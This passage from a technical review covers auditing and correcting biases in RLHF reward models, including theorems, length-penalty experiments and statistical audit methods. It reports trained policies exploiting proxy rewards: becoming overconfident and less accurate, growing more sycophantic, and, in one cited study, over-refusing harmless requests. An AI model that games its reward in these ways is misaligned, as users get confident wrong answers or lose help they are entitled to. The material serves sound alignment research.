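The reward model, the correction and the audit responses are identical in all four rows, so every statistic computed from them is identical too. In the two middle rows, the correction makes the second attribute less common than it would have been, so no bias has moved onto it. Changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 fixes this, because the second attribute then increases by the same amount and the rest of the proof still holds.

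A companion theorem shows that an evaluation can always identify the outcome if it also includes responses from both optimized policies, their true reward, and a list of the spurious attributes. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by averages over these data. The theorem is useful mainly as a guide to what developers should measure.

Developers have to decide how large a change must be to count. Lamparth and colleagues suggest ignoring changes within the margin of sampling error. With ten independent attributes and 95 percent intervals, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will seem to have changed even if none has. Collecting more data shrinks the margins, so smaller changes count, and eventually nearly every successful removal will be classed as contaminated. A threshold based on how much change would matter to users avoids this problem. With either threshold,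 the conclusion covers only the attributes on the list.

### Auditing the policy's own responses

The impossibility proof changes the reference policy while keeping the audit distribution fixed, so it applies to audits that contain no information about the policy developers will train. Public benchmarks with fixed responses are audits of this kind, since many teams use the same reward model with different policies.

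This result doesn't apply to auditors who sample responses from the policy that is about to be trained, as the auditors in the header example did. The four policies in the table would then give four different audits, and auditors who knew the true reward could calculate both correlations directly from their samples. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their result relies on the audit being separate from the policy about to be trained. They note that auditors who know β can reweight the reference policy's responses to estimate both changes, though the estimates become unreliable when the optimized policy favors responses the reference policy rarely gives. Auditors also need a good substitute for true reward on those responses.

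A correction can be poor even when the audit is well matched. In another example from the paper, the reward is the sum of the three attributes plus the square of the first. Increasing the first attribute therefore raises the score of an average response but lowers the score of a response that has very little of it. The measured reliance is 1 for responses like the reference policy's, but −1.4 for responses that average 1.5 standard deviations less of the attribute. Subtracting that negative reliance adds a reward for the attribute.

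At β = 4, the correction from the matched audit lowers true reward by 0.10, while the correction from the other audit raises it by 0.14. The first attribute correlates at 0.2 with true reward under this reference policy, so rewarding it had helped somewhat. Auditors who sample from the right policy can predict this harm, but they would have to estimate the correction's effect on true reward instead of stopping once the measured reliance reached zero.

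A correction also changes the scale of the reward, which has the same effect on training as changing β. In the ten-response example, subtracting the reliance on headers cuts the standard deviation of the scores from 0.96 to 0.72. At the same β, the policy then moves less, and other attributes may change simply because optimization is weaker.

Removing a bias can also increase the scale of the reward. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which the reward model puts weights of 0.5, 1 and 1 on three attributes, and the first has correlations of −0.6 and −0.4 with the other two. The first attribute partly cancels the others, so removing it raises the variance of the score from 1.25 to 2. The standard deviation grows by 26 percent, which strengthens optimization as much as lowering β by 21 percent. Developers who see another attribute increase after such a correction can't tell whether the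 cause was its correlation with the removed attribute or the stronger optimization.

Rescaling the corrected reward to its original standard deviation separates the two explanations on the audit distribution. But during training, some algorithms also divide rewards by their spread among the policy's current responses, which an audit before training does not determine.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

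To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with the GRPO algorithm. The reward was the score from a public 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds. They tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, they also asked for a probability that each answer was correct.

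| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the largest length penalty, the policies gave shorter responses, as intended, but they also became more confident and less accurate. Their AUC, which here measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, fell. None of this happened in training without a penalty, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and they cite evidence that reward models favor confident answers.

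The loss of accuracy is the most important finding, and the evidence for it is reasonably strong. The 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52 with the largest penalty and 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. With the smaller penalty, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to be clear with four seeds.

The evidence that optimization moved from length to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 points with the largest penalty. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward model favored stated confidence on the trained policies' responses, or whether the policies declined to answer more often. An answer with a probability attached is already short, so the policies probably didn't lose accuracy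 by leaving out useful detail. A broader change in the policy seems more likely, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

The researchers also chose the penalties in advance, without estimating how much this reward model favored length. It may not have favored length much, since in a separate test the average correlation between its scores and length within prompts was only 0.13. The largest penalty could therefore have gone well beyond removing a bias and made the reward model favor short answers. Training responses also couldn't exceed 256 tokens, so a preference for length could have little effect in the runs without a penalty. The results are good evidence that a length penalty can do unexpected damage, but they don't show what would happen if developers subtracted exactly the bias they had measured.

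According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues applied a similar penalty to three larger policies in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025). Win rates still fell late in training, and the policies showed a different side effect, becoming too ready to refuse requests. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often penalized and unpenalized policies refused.

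Correlations among attributes don't reliably predict which side effect will occur. In 14,375 responses by eight models to people describing personal conflicts, those that endorsed the user's behavior were on average 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. This correlation suggests that a length penalty could increase sycophancy, but the GRPO runs showed no clear increase. When a user challenged their correct answers, policies trained without the penalty abandoned 58 percent of them and policies trained with the largest penalty abandoned 60 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. The two tests measure different forms of sycophancy, so this is only weak evidence against a link.

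### Two published corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of score against length over many responses and subtracts it from the scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026), by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's last internal layer. In the tests, Lamparth and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt from a small Llama model and selected the one each reward model scored highest.

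On prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests, calibration cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses, but among responses to the same prompt the average rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the within-prompt correlations and how often a judge preferred the corrected reward model's choice to the original one's, after adjusting for length.

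| Reward model | Original correlation | After calibration | After internal edit | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
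| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration turned a mild preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, calibration had the opposite effect and left all five reward models favoring longer answers. The Allen Institute model's accuracy on these problems fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent, while accuracy with the other four changed by at most 0.6 points.

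Differences between prompts could explain both results. Suppose prompts that need 300-word answers get scores 2 points higher on average than prompts that need 100-word answers, but length makes no difference within a prompt. A curve fitted to all the responses will rise by 1 point per 100 words. Subtracting that curve makes the reward model penalize length among responses to the same prompt, which are the responses that selection compares. If prompts that need long answers get lower scores, as difficult math problems might, the same procedure creates a preference for length.

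Both correlations describe samples from the same untrained policy, so this case doesn't involve a change in the responses, although Lamparth and colleagues present it as an example of the gap between measurement and optimization. Auditors could have found the problem without selection or training by calculating the correlation within prompts, as they would to forecast the first effects of training.

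The internal edit did better on four reward models, but the Allen Institute model was an exception. The edit brought that model's within-prompt correlation close to zero but still produced the lowest win rate in the table. The model already favored slightly shorter answers, and moving it toward neutrality made its choices worse. The team didn't measure any other attributes of the chosen responses, so this could be overcorrection or substitution.

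The comparison between the two methods needs some caution. Lamparth and two other developers of the internal edit also worked on the re-evaluation, and the team ran calibration at its default strength without tuning it for each reward model. Most of the differences in win rate are small. The test shows that calibration can fail on particular reward models and prompts, but not that it usually does.

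### Corrections tested after optimization

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models and in methods such as DPO. Five had evidence of lower true reward in at least one setting, although for two the evidence came only from the re-evaluation above. Twelve others reported better results after training or selection. The remaining thirteen did not measure the correction's effect on optimized responses, or did not separate it from that of other changes.

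Removing a measured bias has lowered win rates in some cases and raised them in others. Park and colleagues' length penalty for DPO lowered the win rate on a summarization task from about 56 percent to about 45 percent at one value of β, while the changes in other settings were within the margin of error. *RRM* (2025) added training pairs in which one response had been written for a different prompt. Policies trained with the resulting reward model gave shorter responses, and their length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5 to 52.5 percent. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2026) raised the length-adjusted win rate from 52.4 to 59.9 percent.

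None of the 30 works measured enough to establish success as strictly defined in the table of outcomes. Of the twelve with gains, only three reported any attribute of the optimized responses. All three reported length, and one also found that refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. Without more measurements, we can't tell whether other biases grew, but that doesn't cancel the gains. A developer might well accept a contaminated success if users clearly prefer the new policy. However, most of these results come from one policy and have no margin of error, and researchers are more likely to publish a correction that worked.

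Many corrections are evaluated mainly on fixed responses. *SteerRM*, for example, switches off internal features linked to formatting and reports a gain of 7.3 percentage points in accuracy on the hardest part of a public benchmark. Under the impossibility theorem, such a gain can't establish what will happen to a particular policy.

A newer method comes closer to providing the evidence that the companion theorem requires. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit the weights that turn a reward model's internal representation into a score. For each attribute, they find the direction in the representation that varies with the attribute and reduce the weights along it. A full-strength edit would, again by construction, bring the covariance between score and attribute to zero on the data used to find the direction. They choose the strength separately for each attribute and select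 which edits to combine by examining responses and scores from the new dataset.

They then trained two policies with GRPO, one against the original 7-billion-parameter reward model and one against the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated response quality from 1 to 10 and scored unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
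| Qwen3-4B | None yet | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None yet | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both policies produced shorter, less verbose and less sycophantic responses when trained against the edited reward model than when trained against the original. Quality rose for Qwen and stayed about the same for Llama. These results are better evidence than a near-zero correlation on fixed responses because they show what the policies learned. They also suggest that developers can reduce length without lowering quality if they correct several biases together.

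However, the method can target length, verbosity and sycophancy, so improvements in them are weak evidence about side effects on other attributes. Liu and colleagues did not report the trained policies' stated confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that revealed the damage from the length penalty. A judge that scores general quality could miss a confident wrong answer, particularly if the answer is short and well written.

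## Accuracy before training and results after it

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the better response the higher score. Public benchmarks measure accuracy on fixed responses, but the policy writes different ones during training. Accuracy can therefore go out of date just as a sensitivity can, and it is a useful test case because researchers have compared it with training results for many reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the policy's performance. Later work has identified several causes of this weak correlation, including the change in responses.

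### Low error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask how much harm a reward model can do when its average error is small. They measure the harm as regret:

regret = (best possible true reward − policy's true reward) / (best possible − worst possible)

Regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. The error is the average gap between learned and true reward on the training data, divided by the range of true reward.

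Their positive result requires data that give every possible response some probability. For any limit on regret, a small enough error then keeps every policy that maximizes the learned reward below that limit. For a single prompt, the reason is that such a policy reaches a regret of L only if the reward model scores some response at least as high as the best one, although its true reward is lower by L times the range. The errors on those two responses then add up to at least L. If the rarest response has probability p, they contribute at least p · L to the average error, so an average below p · L rules out a regret of L.

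For language models, p is tiny. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and no realistic test could show that the error is that small.

The negative result starts from a fixed error level instead. A data distribution allows high regret if the responses of some bad policy together make up less than that share of the data, because a reward model can overrate them all and still stay within the error level. At an error level of 1 percent, every distribution is unsafe if there are a hundred bad policies with no responses in common, since the responses of each policy can't all make up more than 1 percent of the data.

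An invented example with one prompt shows how this happens. The last two columns give the best policy under a KL penalty.

| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Share before training | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 | 50% | 72.4% | 2.2% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.5 | 49.9% | 26.6% | 0.0% |
| Harmful, in a rare style | 0 | 2 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 97.8% |

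Before training, the reward model's average error is 0.002, and it correctly ranks 99.6 percent of pairs of unequal quality. Training lowers regret from 0.25 to 0.14 with the stronger penalty but raises it to 0.98 with the weaker one.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a KL penalty doesn't remove the danger in general if, for every prompt, the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give some bad response. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri (2025) gives the example of harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space, which would almost never appear in a reward model's training data. He also stresses that the analysis is worst-case: one bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely developers are to end up with it.

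The analysis also assumes that training finds the best policy for the learned reward. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study training before it reaches that policy, using a simplified policy and exact gradients. They prove that if the proxy and true rewards differ only on responses that are improbable at the start, training on either reward gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. How improbable the responses must be depends exponentially on the length of training. The two results are compatible because an error on a rare response can be harmless early in training and still determine the outcome of a long run.

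### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still hardly improve the policy, because accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* captures those gaps with reward variance, defined for a prompt x and policy π:

reward variance = average, over responses y from π, of (r(x, y) − average score for x)²

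Suppose half of a policy's responses are good and half are bad. One reward model scores the good ones 0.51 and the bad ones 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both are perfectly accurate, but their reward variances are 0.0001 and 0.16. The paper proves that as the variance v shrinks, the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as v^(−1/3).

The covariance formula for early training, applied to gold reward, explains why both properties matter, since for each prompt

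covariance = correlation · (standard deviation of proxy) · (standard deviation of gold)

Accuracy is a rough guide to the correlation, and reward variance gives the proxy's standard deviation. In the example, the second reward model's standard deviation is 40 times as large, so the policy initially improves 40 times as fast. If the two reward models differed only in scale, a higher learning rate or GRPO's rescaling of rewards would make up for the difference.

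The main experiment put all rewards on a common scale. The policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model. A public reward model called ArmoRM supplied the gold reward. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's responses and responses from a public dataset. They made a sixth from the gold reward by shrinking the gaps between scores while preserving the ranking.

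| Training pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because there were only six reward models and the researchers had built one to be accurate but slow. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where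 the gold reward levels off sooner under an imperfect proxy and may fall.

The accuracy columns are the part of the table most informative about sensitivities. Of the five trained reward models, the one that never saw the policy's responses is the most accurate on the dataset and the least accurate on the policy's responses. The reverse is true of the one trained only on the policy's responses. Auditors could therefore rank the same frozen reward models in opposite orders, depending on whether they tested them on the dataset or on the policy's responses.

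### RewardBench 2

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores on their benchmark predict how well reward models work in practice. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They then used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on tasks such as math, coding and factual questions. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with how well the selected responses did on these tasks.

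They then trained the same policy against 17 reward models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 across nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, low benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
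| Tulu-based, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest scores on the benchmark and in selection, but training with them barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning should come from the same lineage as the policy. The mismatch here was small, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. The pattern also appeared with a second value of the KL penalty, but the experiment doesn't show what causes it.

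The table also shows how much a correlation depends on which reward models are included. Benchmark scores and PPO results correlate at 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but at −0.72 without the three low-scoring ones. Among the nine in the first row, benchmark scores differ by 19 points and PPO results by only 1.2. The benchmark is therefore useful for ruling out bad reward models but not for choosing among decent ones. It may be even less useful for predicting overoptimization, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from training, so any later decline wouldn't appear in their results.

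Selection may be easier to predict because best-of-16 stays close to the initial policy, or because it uses only the ranking of responses, which is what accuracy measures. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

### Correlations from 2026

Newer studies also find weak links between accuracy and the results of training, though most of them tested few reward models. The largest is by Shang and colleagues, who trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, with three runs per pairing. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tried ignoring errors on responses that score below the policy's average, since training tends to make such responses rarer anyway. This usually improved the prediction, but the correlation still didn't reach 0.4.

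Giving more weight to responses that the initial policy was likely to write did not consistently help, so the improbable responses in the benchmark were probably not the main problem in these runs. But the weights came from the policy before training, so the test can't rule out errors on responses that became common later.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, report rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, and describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor. With only six reward models, a random ordering would reach 0.37 about one time in four. They measured each model's accuracy precisely, on hundreds of examples, but this doesn't make up for having so few models.

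Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can also lead to opposite results. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that write an explanation before choosing a response. The judges' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. A policy trained with one judge kept improving, while a policy trained with the other collapsed, although the reward rose in both runs. On one benchmark, the explanations from the judge whose policy collapsed missed the real reason in 59 percent of its correct choices, compared with 40 percent for the other judge. For example, when a user is upset, a judge might correctly choose the comforting reply but give its bullet points as the reason.

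Across about seven judges, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's performance, depending on the benchmark. The share of comparisons in which a judge chose correctly and gave a sound explanation had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. Even with so few judges, this stronger correlation is hard to attribute to chance, while the true correlation for accuracy could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. However, the team had trained some of the judges specifically to give sound explanations, and a judge's written explanation may not be what determined its choice.

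*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) found that in creative writing, judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate at every size than judges that gave only a verdict. But when each judge compared fresh pairs of stories from a policy in training, the verdict-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate test, one reasoning judge gave a better training signal at 79.2 percent accuracy than it did after further training, when its accuracy was 82.3 percent.

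The ratings came from a larger verdict-only judge in the same model family, which could favor policies trained by similar judges. A different judge preferred those policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, so their advantage may not reflect better writing. The team had also trained the verdict-only and reasoning judges differently. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a judge's accuracy doesn't determine the outcome of training than that judges shouldn't reason.

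### Consequences for attribute sensitivities

The experiment with five reward models shows that changing the responses can reverse a ranking by accuracy. An audit that ranks reward models by sensitivity to headers could fail in the same way if the effect of headers differs between the two sets of responses.

Accuracy can predict the results of training poorly even when no sensitivity has changed. Suppose headers raise scores by 0.8 standard deviations in two reward models, and a standard deviation on the policy's responses is 0.01 points for the first model and 0.4 points for the second. Headers then add 0.008 points in the first and 0.32 in the second. An algorithm that doesn't rescale rewards will initially spread headers 40 times as fast with the second model, even if both sensitivities stay the same.

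A reward model's sensitivities might also explain results that its accuracy can't. Lai and colleagues' two judges were about equally accurate but gave different reasons. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Measuring the models' sensitivity to length might have predicted that difference, but neither study edited responses and scored them again to test this.

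A policy can score well on gold reward even when an attribute of its outputs has changed a lot. In one of Raychev and colleagues' winning runs, 94 percent of the policy's stories began with the same line.

None of these studies measured the same attribute sensitivities before and after training, or tested whether sensitivities on fixed responses predict which attributes a policy will learn. The closest evidence is still the forecasting study by Wang and colleagues, which used few reward models and a small policy. A test on the scale of RewardBench 2's selection experiment would require training a policy against each of about a hundred reward models, whereas selection can reuse the same 16 responses for all of them.

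## What an audit should report

How much evidence an audit needs depends on what it claims. Take three claims about headers:

1. This reward model rewards headers on these responses.
2. It will still reward headers after training.
3. Training will not make headers more common.

To support the first claim, auditors need a sample of responses scored with and without headers, a named measure and a margin of error. The second claim is about responses nobody has seen yet, so auditors also need to know how the effect varies between responses and which responses training will favor. The third claim is about the policy, and it doesn't follow from the second claim or its opposite, because headers can become more common without affecting the score, or rarer even though they raise it.

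The weaker version of the second claim is that the average effect keeps its sign, and the stronger version is that it also keeps its size. If headers add 1.2 to the score of long answers and 0.2 to that of short ones, and these effects don't change, the average stays positive however the mix of lengths changes, but it could lie anywhere between 0.2 and 1.2. A team that only wants to know whether headers will keep raising the score therefore needs less evidence than a team that plans to subtract a fixed amount from it.

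### The checklist

To support the second or third claim, an audit should report:

1. The measure and the distribution. In the earlier data set of ten responses, the figure for headers ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 depending on the measure. Auditors should also say where the prompts and responses came from.
2. The class of changes covered. A sensitivity can only be stable under stated changes, here a set of reference policies, an optimizer and a range of KL divergence. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least two reference policies of different lineages.
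3. Effects within groups of responses. The useful groups are those that training is likely to make more common, such as long answers if length has a large positive within-prompt covariance with the score.
4. Joint deletions. Deleting two attributes separately and then together reveals whether the effect of one depends on the other. Eight attributes make 28 pairs, so auditors might start with attributes that tend to occur together.
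5. Repeat measurements on optimized responses. Best-of-n samples are cheap, but in the rent study they gave no sign of the formatting problem that appeared in training. Auditors therefore need a short training run as well.
6. Within-prompt covariances, which the third claim depends on. Wang and colleagues suggest sampling about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, with the same decoding settings as in training.
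7. Changes in attributes that nobody targeted. Lamparth and colleagues ask for at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Their sufficiency theorem also requires a measure of true reward on the optimized responses.
8. The scale of the reward. It affects training in the same way as β, so auditors should give the spread of scores, both overall and within prompts.
9. The point at which to measure again. This could be a KL divergence beyond which the auditors have no data. Forecasts of quality may fail earlier than forecasts of formatting.

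### Estimating a sensitivity without training

Auditors can estimate a sensitivity on the optimized distribution before anyone trains a policy. A large enough sample from the reference policy contains the right responses in the wrong proportions. Weighting each response by exp(r/β), the factor in the formula for the best policy, corrects them. Write τ for the effect of headers on a response's score. For a single prompt,

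estimate = (sum of exp(r/β) · τ) / (sum of exp(r/β))

where both sums run over the sampled responses. Auditors then average the estimates over prompts. As with covariances, they have to work within prompts, because pooled weights would favor the prompts with the highest scores. Replacing τ with the amount of an attribute gives a forecast of how common the attribute will become, which bears on the third claim.

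In the earlier example with opening and closing summaries, a representative sample of 1,000 responses has 784 with no summary, 16 with only an opening one, 196 with only a closing one and 4 with both. At β = 0.2, the responses in these groups have weights of 1, 148, 148 and 12, respectively. An opening summary has an average effect of 0.70 without the weights and −0.35 with them. These match its average effects before and after optimization, so the auditors would have found the change of sign without training anything.

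The method, known as importance sampling, becomes impractical as the policy moves further from the reference policy. Because KL divergence averages log(π/π₀), a typical response from the optimized policy is about exp(KL) times as probable under that policy as under the reference policy. Auditors need roughly that many reference samples per prompt to see one such response, which is about 7 at 2 nats, 150 at 5 nats and 22,000 at 10 nats. The policies in the rent study ended at least 112 nats from their starting point, which would require more than 10⁴⁸ samples.

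In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient when log(π/π₀) varies little around its average. The result also covers weights divided by their sum, as in the formula above. It gives the order of magnitude of the required sample size, and a precise estimate takes more samples.

Sampling too few responses per prompt also biases the estimate. With 16 responses, the most extreme weighting puts all the weight on one response, which is a shift of only log 16, or 2.8 nats. The estimate then describes a policy that has moved less than the real one will. Adding more prompts reduces the random error but not this bias.

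A small estimated variance doesn't show that an audit has enough samples, because the sample may be missing the responses that would increase it. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and mention 0.01 as a possible threshold. They also show how this check can fail. Suppose one response in a million makes up half of the optimized distribution. A sample of a thousand will almost certainly miss it, and the sampled weights will look even.

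The weights also assume that training reaches the optimum. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the fitted response after 200 steps was about a quarter of what β implied. Auditors should therefore repeat the calculation with several larger values of β, which describe a policy that stops short of the optimum.

### Testing across environments

If the average effect of headers differs between two sets of responses, auditors will want to know what it depends on. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed a method for a similar problem. They start with data from several environments, such as measurements of gene activity with and without experimental changes to other genes. The method looks for variables that predict a target in the same way in every environment:

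1. For each subset of the candidate variables, including the empty one, fit a regression of the target on that subset.
2. Reject the subset if the coefficients or the variance of the errors differ between environments.
3. Report the variables that all the remaining subsets have in common.

The method assumes that some subset of variables predicts the target in the same way in every environment. The target's direct causes do so in the models the paper studies, provided that no environment interferes with the target itself. If the tests wrongly reject this subset at most 5 percent of the time, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every reported variable belongs to it. With only one environment, there is nothing to compare, so even the empty subset passes the tests and the method identifies no causes. An audit of a single set of responses has the same limitation.

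For an audit, the target could be the effect of headers on each response's score, and the candidates could be length, list markers and topic. The environments could be reference samples, best-of-16 samples, responses after a short training run and responses from another reference policy. In the header example, the empty subset fails because the average effect rises from 0.8 to 1.15. Length survives because the effect within each length group, long or short, is the same in both environments.

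As long as the reward model stays frozen, at least one description of a response, its complete text, must have stable effects on the reward. Auditors need to find a short description that does too. Weichwald and Peters (2020) explain in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* that a model that doesn't generalize has either the wrong variables or the wrong level of detail. If length doesn't have stable effects, auditors might add list markers as a variable, or divide length into useful detail and padding.

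The statistical guarantee doesn't fully carry over to reward models. Best-of-n and training favor high scores, and a response's score includes the effect of any headers it has. Among long answers with headers, they may therefore favor those in which headers add the most. The measured effect of headers in long answers could then rise even if length were the only candidate that mattered. The procedure is still a useful way to find a description, but auditors should test how stable the effects in that description are.

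### Why finding no change is not enough

Peters and colleagues' method keeps a subset of variables if the test finds no difference, so with little data it keeps nearly every subset. This does no harm there, because the method reports only the variables shared by all the subsets it keeps, and more subsets have fewer variables in common. But if auditors certified a sensitivity as stable whenever they found no significant change, a smaller sample would make certification easier. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a conventional p-value can count only against the hypothesis of no effect. Super exogeneity tests in economics have the same weakness when they miss most real changes.

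Auditors can show that a difference is smaller than a tolerance they chose beforehand, although, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, no statistical procedure can show from a sample that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a method that uses two one-sided tests. With a tolerance of 0.10, one test has to rule out a fall of 0.10 or more, and the other a rise of 0.10 or more. Both succeed at the 5 percent level when the 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10.

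Suppose a small audit finds a change of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.10. The change is not significant, but its 90 percent interval runs from −0.04 to 0.28, so the audit hasn't shown stability. A large audit finds a change of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01. This change is significant, but its interval of 0.01 to 0.05 is well within the tolerance. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports a similar result for four models. Their accuracy differed significantly between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 percentage points, and the tolerance was 10.

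The tolerance should depend on how much a change in an effect would alter the policy. If the effect of headers grows by 0.10 standard deviations, the odds of headers under the best policy grow by a factor of exp(0.10/β). This factor is 1.3 at β = 0.4 and 2.7 at β = 0.1, so the tolerance should be tighter when optimization is stronger.

Auditors who choose a tolerance after seeing the results can pick one that the data will pass. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that call tools, labels one of its equivalence tests exploratory for this reason. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest tolerance that its data would pass, so readers can compare it with their own requirements.

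The sample size also depends on the tolerance. Suppose header effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 and their true average doesn't change. With a tolerance of 0.10, auditors need about 430 independent responses in each set for an 80 percent chance of passing the test. Halving the tolerance quadruples this number. Several responses to the same prompt provide less information than the same number of independent responses, so auditors should compute the margin of error by resampling whole prompts.

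### A worked audit

In this invented audit, a team plans to train a policy against a frozen reward model, and auditors test all three claims about headers. Before collecting data, the auditors set a tolerance of 0.10 standard deviations for the effect of headers and a limit of 5 percentage points on any increase in header use. They fix the unit at one standard deviation of the reference policy's scores, which is 2 raw points.

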